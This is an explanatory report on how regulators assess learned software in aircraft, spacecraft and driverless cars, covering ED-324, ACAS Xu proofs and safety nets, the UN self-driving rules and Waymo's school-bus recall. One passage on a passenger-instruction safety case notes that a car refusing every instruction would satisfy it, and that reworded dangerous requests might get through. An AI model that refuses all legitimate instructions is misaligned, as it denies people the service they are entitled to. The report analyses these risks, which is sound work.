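EASA's approach is learning assurance, which replaces line-by-line checks with evidence about data, training and testing. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has been turning this approach into a standard that will be called both ED-324 and ARP6983.

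Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. The new standard adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. It applies to a "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more models and the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. The table shows the main stages for a hypothetical network that picks landing spots for a delivery drone.

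| Stage | What the developer has to show | Landing-spot example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and operational domain | What the network must do, how well and in what conditions | Reject any spot within five metres of a person, in daylight, from up to 40 metres above |
| Data | The data is complete, correctly labelled and typical of the domain | Pictures of gardens and car parks in every season, with each person and wire marked |
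| Training | How this version came about | A record linking the version to its pictures and settings |
| Model verification | The trained network meets its requirements on separate data | Error rates in towns missing from the training pictures, and under slight changes of light |
| Implementation | The network on the aircraft behaves as the trained one did | The same tests on the drone's own processor |

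This restores some traceability. If the drone lands on a washing line, an investigator can check whether the requirements mentioned washing lines, whether the pictures included any and whether they were labelled, but still can't find the part of the network that should have recognised one.

The operational domain is important because it determines which data counts as complete, and it is hard to define for an action model. It is easy to check conditions such as "daylight" and "below 40 metres", but impossible to list everything that might be in a garden. EASA sets objectives for all this, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators haven't specified the tools or methods for meeting them.

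### An unfinished standard

ED-324 is behind schedule. In mid-2025, EUROCAE aimed to publish it by the end of that year. By August 2025, the target had moved to June 2026, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's slides for an FAA meeting. A first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. In early December 2026, *WG-114*, EUROCAE's public page for the committee, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December and a meeting due on 7 December.

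The first edition will also leave out most of what an action model needs:

- **Levels A and B.** It stops at level C, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for anything higher.
- **Reinforcement learning.** It covers only supervised learning, in which the developer supplies the right answer for each example. EUROCAE plans a separate analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning by 30 June 2027, and a second edition is meant to follow.
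- **Learning in service.** The developer has to finish training before the network flies, and the network can't change afterwards.
- **Security and human factors.** EUROCAE is preparing separate reports on both.

The policies that flew the Delft racing drone and turned the InnoCube satellite were both trained by reinforcement learning, so neither would qualify for use on a certified aircraft. OpenFlyV2 wouldn't qualify either, because of its second stage of training. A planner trained purely by imitation uses an eligible type of learning, but a planner that controls an aircraft's path can often cause a fatal accident, which would put it above level C.

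### EASA's levels and its 2026 rules

EASA also sorts AI into four levels by how much a person is involved, according to its September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026).

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Software that sorts flight recordings |
| 1 | Helps a person to understand or decide | A tool that suggests a cruising altitude |
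| 2 | Decides or acts while a person oversees it | OpenFlyV2's test flights, with an observer ready to end them |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | A delivery drone that nobody is watching |

The examples are illustrations and do not come from EASA. These levels are different from the DALs, and a system with a low AI level can still be dangerous. For example, a collision-avoidance system that only advises the pilot is at Level 1, but wrong advice could cause two aircraft to collide.

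EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, partly to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. They set general standards for AI at Levels 1 and 2, which a second proposal will adapt to particular areas of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, but EASA had not published its responses as of September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

Approval of Level 3 systems is further off. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its guidance that covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning for the first time, including flights where the person in charge is remote or absent. The draft doesn't change what EASA will approve. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only supervised learning that is completed before flight, and no learned software at DAL A or B.

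### The FAA's approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general guidance. Its best-known case is a Collins Aerospace tool that recommends cruising altitudes, using a small neural network in place of a slow calculation. The pilot can ignore the recommendation, so the tool is only at level D. Collins documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on how such evidence could meet the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this as proof that the existing process can handle learned software (Cofer works for Collins). The case shows this only for a level D tool that advises a pilot, not for a planner that flies the aircraft.

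FAA officials also worry that ED-324 focuses mostly on how developers work and too little on the finished network. They want each developer to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the network's expected error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data covers every valid input. The criticism is fair, because a team can follow every step of a process and still produce a network that fails in low sun. But measurements cover only the conditions that somebody thought to measure.

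In June 2026 the FAA published *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, which assesses methods of testing and verifying learned software and of limiting the harm it can do, including runtime assurance. The report finds great potential in autonomous flight control and collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. It recommends better ways to handle uncertainty in the models, new standards and certification processes specifically for AI, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI.

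These recommendations go further than the FAA's 2024 roadmap, which favours existing processes unless they are clearly insufficient. The research ended in September 2024, before Alpamayo-R1 or OpenFlyV2 came out. Larger models have since made the problem harder.

The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) followed a month later and addresses DAL A, the level that ED-324 does not cover. It uses "overarching properties", an alternative to a long list of required steps. The developer argues that the intended behaviour is right, that the system does what was intended, and that anything extra it does is harmless. The last claim is the hardest to support for a network, for the same reason that extraneous code is hard to address.

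### What solvers proved about ACAS Xu

Collision avoidance is the most thoroughly studied use of learned systems where a failure could be catastrophic. ACAS X is the planned successor to the system that now directs airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also advise turns. Its designers scored every possible advisory for each situation and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the software looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score.

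The table is too big for a recent flight-management computer, which has about half a gigabyte of memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full calculation fills hundreds of gigabytes, and that the table for turns still exceeds two gigabytes after a 180-fold reduction. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes. The best-known set has 45 networks, each with five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

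Tests can't rule out a bad answer somewhere between the tested situations, but a proof can. Take a network with just two neurons, where each neuron passes on its input if that is positive and otherwise outputs zero:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 2)

Suppose an engineer wants to verify that y never exceeds 2 for any x from 0 to 5. A solver can cover these infinitely many inputs with two short calculations by splitting the range at x = 2, where the second neuron switches on. If x is 2 or less, that neuron outputs zero, so y = x, which is at most 2. If x is more than 2, y = x − (x − 2) = 2.

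In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver that does this for much larger networks, and applied it to ten properties of the early ACAS Xu networks. One property was that the network never reports "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this property covers every combination of distance, angle and speed within the stated limits, whereas flight tests can cover only some of them.

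### Why this doesn't reach large planners

The number of cases can double with each neuron, so 300 neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids most of the case splits, but Christensen and colleagues note that the computation it needs still grows exponentially with the size of the network. They also cite a comparison of several verification methods for collision avoidance, in which no tool could both settle every case and scale up.

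*EponaX* has about 150,000 times as many parameters as one ACAS Xu network, and it is also built differently. The splitting works because each neuron is either on or off, and the network is a linear formula once those states are fixed. Models adapted from language models multiply varying quantities together, which gives curves instead of straight pieces. Researchers can bound the curves, but the bounds get looser with every layer.

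Even with a perfect solver, engineers would have to specify what to prove. ACAS Xu takes a handful of numbers with known meanings, so an engineer can write "straight ahead and approaching" as limits on distance, angle and speed. But one of Alpamayo-R1's camera images consists of about 376,000 numbers, and nobody has a formula that picks out the images containing a pedestrian. A solver could prove that slightly brightening one image doesn't change the plan by more than a metre, which is useful, but the proof wouldn't apply to images of the next street.

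### Safety nets

Proving ten properties also doesn't show that a network matches the ACAS table everywhere else. To create a safety net, the developer runs the network on every situation in the table and stores the correct advice for each one it gets wrong. In flight, the software checks the stored list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't on it.

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents.

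| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, with three layers of 100 neurons | 9, with five layers of 100 neurons |
| Situations checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221 MiB |
| Time per answer on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Both would fit on current aircraft computers, and both run far faster than the once-per-second rate that ACAS X needs. Corrections make up nearly all of VCAS's size, because 2% of 36.5 million situations is still about 800,000. The team estimates that more compact storage would reduce VCAS to 20 MiB.

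#### Meeting EASA's objectives

One of EASA's objectives asks for a numerical limit on how much worse a network may do on new inputs than on its training data. For large networks this is close to hopeless with standard theory. If training could have produced any of N different networks, and the developer used n independent examples, then with 95% confidence the error rate on new inputs exceeds the training error rate by at most

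√(ln(20N) / 2n)

An HCAS network has about 21,000 parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, the developer would need nearly 600 million examples to reduce this limit to one percentage point. A planner with two billion parameters would require 55 trillion. As Christensen and colleagues note, EASA acknowledges in its own guidance that such limits are usually too loose for large networks.

A safety net avoids the calculation because there are no new inputs. The developer trains the network on every situation in the table, checks it on each one and stores a correction for every error, so the gap is zero. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets the objective, along with EASA's requirement to verify the network against its specification. This is their own reading of the guidance. It is persuasive, but the network meets the objectives by not having to generalise, and generalisation is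 the main reason for using learning in a planner. They note that even a very poor network would pass, because the stored corrections would fix its errors.

#### Where safety nets don't apply

The guarantee holds only for the situations in the table. For example, the other aircraft's direction has 41 possible values, spaced about nine degrees apart around a full circle, and the software rounds the real direction to the nearest one. An aircraft 10,000 feet away could therefore be almost 800 feet to one side of where the software places it. The original systems blend the scores of neighbouring entries instead of rounding. In 2021 Mathieu Damour and colleagues proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for one value of the time until the two aircraft would be closest, and with both aircraft's speeds fixed.

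The simplified systems also leave a lot out. HCAS assumes both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Covering the full range of ACAS Xu would take about 1.2 billion situations for each network, compared with 54,000 for HCAS.

A safety net also reproduces any errors in its table. If the designers' model of how aircraft move is wrong, the net will reliably give wrong advice. Building a net also requires a finite table of correct answers, which nobody has for driving or for flying between buildings. For Alpamayo-R1, a table of every possible camera image would need so many entries that the count would be more than 900,000 digits long. Safety nets could still suit small, well-defined functions in a vehicle, such as deciding when a drone should abandon its route.

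### Spacecraft

A regulator has to approve an autopilot's design before an airline can use it, whereas a space agency can decide for itself whether unproven software is safe enough for its own probe. The agency is risking mainly its own money and science, and it sets the standards and accepts the remaining risk, within limits on matters such as crew safety, re-entry and contamination of other worlds. This is partly why reinforcement-learning policies have already controlled InnoCube and Astrobee, while there is still no established way to assess them for use in aviation.

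European missions mostly follow standards from ECSS, a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry. These standards had the same gap as DO-178C. In a 2021 conference talk, *Handbook*, the Airbus engineer Brauer said that AI could not be verified for critical uses in space because the ECSS requirements assumed deterministic software. ECSS set up a working group that year, which led to its *Machine learning handbook* (2024).

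The handbook gives guidelines for choosing and checking data and for training and testing models. It places the model inside a "safety cage", which works much like runtime assurance. It concentrates on supervised and unsupervised learning, so it largely doesn't cover the policies that have flown. Its guidelines are not binding. ECSS (2025) lists a machine-learning standard, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, as a new document, which could become binding if a customer wrote it into a contract.

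The handbook covers more critical software than ED-324 does. ESA's *Advancing the European space industry with AI* lists the handbook's scope as criticality categories B, C and D. Category A is for software that could cause a death, while B includes software whose failure could lose the mission. A team could therefore use the handbook for a planner whose mistake would destroy an uncrewed probe. However, the categories aren't equivalent to DALs, and the handbook's advice on building such a planner is not evidence that the planner works.

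NASA's software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2, classify software by its use. Class A covers software for crewed spacecraft, and class B includes the flight software of robotic ones. Developers of flight software must keep two-way links between requirements, code and tests, as under DO-178C, so a learned planner breaks these links at the same point. But a project can ask to depart from a requirement, and designated NASA engineers can agree if they accept the reasons and the risk. NASA's work on evidence for learned components has so far dealt more with aircraft than with spacecraft. NASA (2024) listed the kinds of evidence that a developer would need to include such a component in an aircraft system.

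The Mars drives that Claude planned largely avoided the problem, since engineers could check Claude's route before the rover moved. In its September paper, EASA similarly wrote that a software tool in aviation may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies all its output. This works for a plan that people have hours to study. But nobody has time to check a landing spot that a lander chooses during its descent, so the lander's developers would have to supply evidence about the model itself.

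## What must makers of driverless cars prove, and what has happened on the road?

Car regulators have moved faster than aviation regulators to accept learned software. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. A maker must write a safety case, support it with tests, and keep reporting on its cars once they are in use, but it doesn't have to trace each requirement to a line of code.

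### The UN rules

The forum, known as WP.29, adopted two texts with similar content. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The other text, a Global Technical Regulation, belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China, which never joined the 1958 agreement.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the second text's requirements. The maker must run a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding hazards, deciding who can stop a software release and reporting near misses to the engineers. It must write a safety case covering the whole task of driving, and test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Once the cars are in service, it must monitor them and report on their safety.

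According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, auditors must examine the safety management system, simulators must meet credibility criteria, and each car must store safety-relevant data. This data will be very important for investigating crashes that involve learned planners, because investigators can't rely on a planner's own explanation.

The car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and pose no "unreasonable risk", but the rules don't put a number on either standard. According to the session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and reporting than on pass/fail tests. This suits learned planners, since a maker could train a network to pass any fixed test without making it safer elsewhere. But the result then depends on how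 well assessors notice what a maker left out. Assessors in two countries might judge the same safety case differently, and the forum is writing guidance to reduce that.

In May, the experts discussed a proposal to define animals as road users. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian behaviour, but some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The group put off the decision until July.

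Neither text binds a carmaker directly. A country that applies Regulation 185 must accept approvals from other countries that apply it, although its own traffic law still determines whether a car may carry passengers without a driver. Countries that voted for the Global Technical Regulation must consider putting it into their own law, but can decide not to. China is writing a more detailed national regulation based on the draft. The United States helped write the rules and announced that it would publish the draft for public comment, so the rules don't yet apply to Waymo or Tesla in the United States.

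### Self-certification and the Cybercab

In the United States, no federal authority approves a car before it goes on sale. The maker certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates if it appears not to comply. These standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but not how well software drives. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars, but a company can meet every federal equipment standard without showing anyone a safety case.

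Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, two-seat robotaxis designed to run without a driver, into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The next day, NHTSA opened an "audit query" into how Tesla had certified the cars, covering about 1,000 vehicles according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026). WardsAuto reports that Tesla certified that the car met all the standards, and that NHTSA wants to know how far this depended on Tesla deciding that some of them didn't apply.

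NHTSA is rewriting several of these standards, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, and wants to remove barriers to driverless cars. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes Tesla and the government as sharing a goal but perhaps disagreeing about the pace. The old standards remain in force until the new ones are ready.

The query concerns features such as pedals and mirrors, and it isn't a finding that the Cybercab breaks any standard. Whether Tesla wins or loses on those points, the result will say little about how safe its planner is, such as how often the car would hit a cyclist. Under Regulation 185, by contrast, the maker would have had to present its case for the safety of the driving before the cars went into service.

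### A safety case for a passenger's instruction

Makers usually organise a safety case around voluntary industry standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a failed sensor or a frozen computer. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera can't make out a white trailer in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI components, including their training data, testing and monitoring in use. Most failures of learned planners come under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, because the computer is usually working as its makers intended.

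None of the three provides a ready-made argument that a car that takes instructions from its passengers is safe. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, propose one and apply it to SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator. They begin with the type of hazard analysis used in ISO 26262. They list five functions SimLingo should perform, including rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine manoeuvres, such as overtaking and reversing. For each manoeuvre, they consider what would happen if one of those functions failed, and rate how severe, likely and controllable the result would be.

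Suppose a passenger tells the car to back up to drop them closer to a shop, while a child is walking behind the car. The table gives a short safety case of the kind Yu and colleagues suggest. The child and the details in the last two rows are illustrative.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car is sufficiently safe to use in CARLA, with a camera as its sensor and other road users moving at random |
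| Hazard | The car obeys an instruction to reverse and hits someone |
| Narrower claim | The car rejects dangerous instructions to reverse |
| Argument | It understands the instruction, detects that the way isn't clear, and stays where it is |
| Evidence | Trials with many instructions, wordings and obstacles |

A car that refused every instruction would satisfy this argument, so Yu and colleagues add a second argument that the car accepts safe instructions. They do this partly because the simulator gives penalty points to a car that ignores safe instructions.

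The last step in Yu and colleagues' method, gathering evidence, is the weakest. The engineer searches the system's documents for something to support each of the narrowest claims, and people who look for support tend to find it. The engineer should also look for evidence against each claim, such as cases in which the car obeyed a dangerous instruction. Yu and colleagues give no figure for how often SimLingo rejects such instructions.

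Even a perfect test result would not rule out failures on the road. If engineers gave the car 3,000 dangerous instructions and it rejected all of them, the zero-failure calculation would support a claim that it obeys fewer than one in 1,000. If a fleet carried a million passengers a week and one in 10,000 said something dangerous, it would receive 100 dangerous instructions a week. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, it would obey one about every ten weeks.

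The calculation also assumes that real passengers talk like the test instructions. A car might be sensitive to wording, as some of the drone models were, and reject "reverse now" but obey "could you just roll back a bit?" Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to future work.

They also point out that whether an instruction is safe depends on the situation. "Back up" is harmless in an empty car park but not when a child is behind the car, so the car has to check behind it rather than rely on a list of banned phrases. If SimLingo's camera faces forwards, training on language would not let it detect the child, and the argument would fail at its second step. Writing the argument out makes this gap easy to spot, so the method is useful even without the evidence.

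### Waymo's crash record

SimLingo has driven only in a simulator, but Waymo's cars have driven unsupervised on public roads. The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison of them with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo. It covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel and sorts the crashes into 11 types. Its human benchmark comes from state records of crashes and mileage, adjusted to passenger vehicles and to the places where Waymo operates. The paper counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

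Crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most. Waymo had 96% fewer with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag went off (76% to 98%). It also reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists.

Waymo has since extended the comparison on its own website with data up to June 2026, covering about 271 million driverless miles across the five cities listed. Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance (55 fewer crashes), and 82% fewer with an airbag deployment (357 fewer).

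These figures imply about three serious crashes, against 58 expected from human drivers. Chance can strongly affect a count this small, and a standard calculation puts the reduction between 85% and 99%, ignoring any error in the benchmark. There were about 78 airbag crashes against 435 expected, which gives a range of 78% to 86%. Even the low end of each range is a large improvement on the average driver.

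#### Criticisms and replies

Waymo evaluates its own safety, which is the most obvious criticism of its results, but peer reviewers have checked its methods. Companies must also report driverless crashes to the federal government, so Waymo can't simply leave out the bad ones. Insurance data support its results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper on insurance pricing, describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles, though Waymo carried it out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it isn't fully independent either. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Against newer cars with driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of other people's cars explains little of the difference.

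*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) checks the pattern without mileage figures. It compares the types of crash that driverless cars from all reporting companies had between 2021 and 2024 with those of human drivers. For example, if all crashes fell by 80% and intersection crashes by 96%, the share of crashes that happen at intersections would fall to a fifth of what it was. The study finds that this method and the mileage-based one agree on this kind of shift. It can't show that driverless cars crash less often overall, because a company could have the same mix of crashes at ten times the rate.

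Critics also object that Waymo drives only on city roads it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The benchmark partly accounts for this because it comes from the same areas, but the result applies only to Waymo's service in those cities.

The comparison is also with an average that includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The UN rules set a higher standard, that of a competent driver. Reductions of 80% or more are large enough that Waymo's cars might meet that standard too, but Waymo's published comparison doesn't test this directly.

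The strongest objection to the safety claims, it seems to me, is that crash figures leave out some harms. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) notes that blocked intersections and delays to emergency vehicles rarely appear in the federal data. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance by two minutes could contribute to a death without crashing.

#### What the miles show about deaths

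At the national rate for 2025, 271 million miles of human driving would involve about three deaths. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average would have one death or none over that distance about one time in five, so a low count would be weak evidence that the fleet was safer. Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 272 million miles that the zero-failure calculation requires.

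The serious-injury figures are better evidence. Fatal crashes are usually of the same kinds as crashes that cause serious injuries, and Waymo has had very few of the two combined. Its cars are therefore likely to be involved in fewer deaths per mile too, but this is an inference. It would be wrong if the planner avoided ordinary crashes but had a rare fault that killed several people at once.

### The school-bus case

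In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses. None of these events caused a collision, according to Waymo, so they don't count against it in any of the comparisons above.

Waymo explained the original fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way. Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September. The first known event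 was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus whose stop arm was still out.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report about a similar incident. That month, Waymo's engineers noticed that their cars were passing stopped buses more often, and found the cause. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release a fix without waiting for the next regular update. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. After the fix, the cars no longer put getting out of the way ahead of staying still for the bus. The same release included other changes to how the cars behaved around school buses.

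The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo told it about software updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of these may have happened before every car had the fix. By then the district had counted 19 incidents, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing in front of it. The district asked Waymo to stop driving around schools when children were arriving and leaving. Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped and whether it planned a recall.

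Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. The filing covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, and listed 12 traffic citations. Waymo said it believed its cars were now better than human drivers in these situations.

The incidents continued, and by mid-January 2026 the Austin district had counted 24, the latest on 12 January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is looking into the 12 January incident and others but has not yet determined a probable cause.

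#### The November 2026 query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. In its filing, NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and states that most of those it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the filing and notes that NHTSA has kept the total confidential. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, confirms that the query will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

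Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March".

NHTSA hasn't found a cause for the later incidents. They may come from the original fault, a problem the fix introduced, or an unrelated weakness, and the cause may vary between incidents. A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand another recall, but it isn't a finding that the fix failed.

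Waymo's cars could have passed buses much less often per mile after the fix, even though most of the incidents happened then. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished the fix, and NHTSA then had most of a year to collect later incidents. The fleet was also growing, and school districts were watching for Waymo's cars. Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can work out the rate without the total number of incidents, their dates and the number of buses the cars met. The figures do show that the fix didn't end the problem.

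Waymo's reply is limited in a similar way. An event leads to a citation only if somebody records it and somebody issues a ticket, and the first known event, in September 2025, didn't lead to one. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when there are few school buses to pass. Waymo could settle much of this by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars meet each month and how many they pass.

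A separate NHTSA (2026) investigation concerns a collision on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. Whether the car could have avoided the collision depends largely on its speed before the child came into view, since no safety check can stop a car in less than its braking distance. A crossing guard and other children were nearby, which would give a careful driver reason to slow down early.

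In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). On 30 November, it issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars after cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). These recalls, like the one over school buses, concern rules, closures or signals that a car must obey even when nothing is in its way. A low crash rate doesn't show that a planner handles such situations well.

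### Why a new model needs a new argument

The August 2025 release changed the predictions that the feature for making way relied on, and behaviour that had been harmless became dangerous. The feature itself and the instruction to stop for school buses stayed the same, so engineers who checked only the parts they had edited would probably have missed the problem. Retraining a large network is even harder to check, because training can adjust all of its weights at once and nobody can list which behaviours have changed.

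An updated model can have a better average score than the old one and still fail in scenes the old one handled. Suppose the old model fails 100 of 10,000 test scenes and the new one fails 80. The new model may have fixed 20 failures and added none, or it may have fixed 90 and added 70. In the second case, the car has 70 failures that nobody has studied, and its maker may have designed its precautions around the old ones. A safety case for an update therefore has to compare the two versions scene by scene.

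Some of the evidence in a safety case does survive an update:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Tests of brakes, cameras and other hardware | Still valid |
| List of hazards | Still useful, but the new model may fail in ways that aren't on it |
| Results from simulation and the track | Out of date until someone repeats the tests |
| Miles driven by earlier versions | Good evidence about the company, weaker evidence about this planner |
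| Proof that a separate monitor works | Valid if the monitor doesn't use the retrained network's outputs |

Simulations are easy to repeat, so developers rely mainly on them in the days before a release. But a simulator contains only the scenes that engineers thought of. Waymo had tested the August release, and its validation layer checks traffic laws, yet its cars still drove past the buses.

Road driving can fill some of the gaps, and faster than it once could. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove about 15 million miles a month in its four largest markets. Human drivers would have about 25 airbag crashes and three serious-injury crashes over that distance. If Waymo released a new planner every month, it could tell within the month whether airbag crashes had become much more common, but it would have only a rough indication for serious injuries and almost none for deaths.

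Rare situations are harder to monitor than common crashes. Releasing software to a few cars first limits the harm from a new fault, but those cars may not encounter the situation that exposes it before the wider release. Waymo's August release had been out for more than four weeks, and on most of the fleet for about a week, before the first known school-bus event. All the affected cars then had the same fault for up to eight more weeks, until Waymo finished installing the fix.
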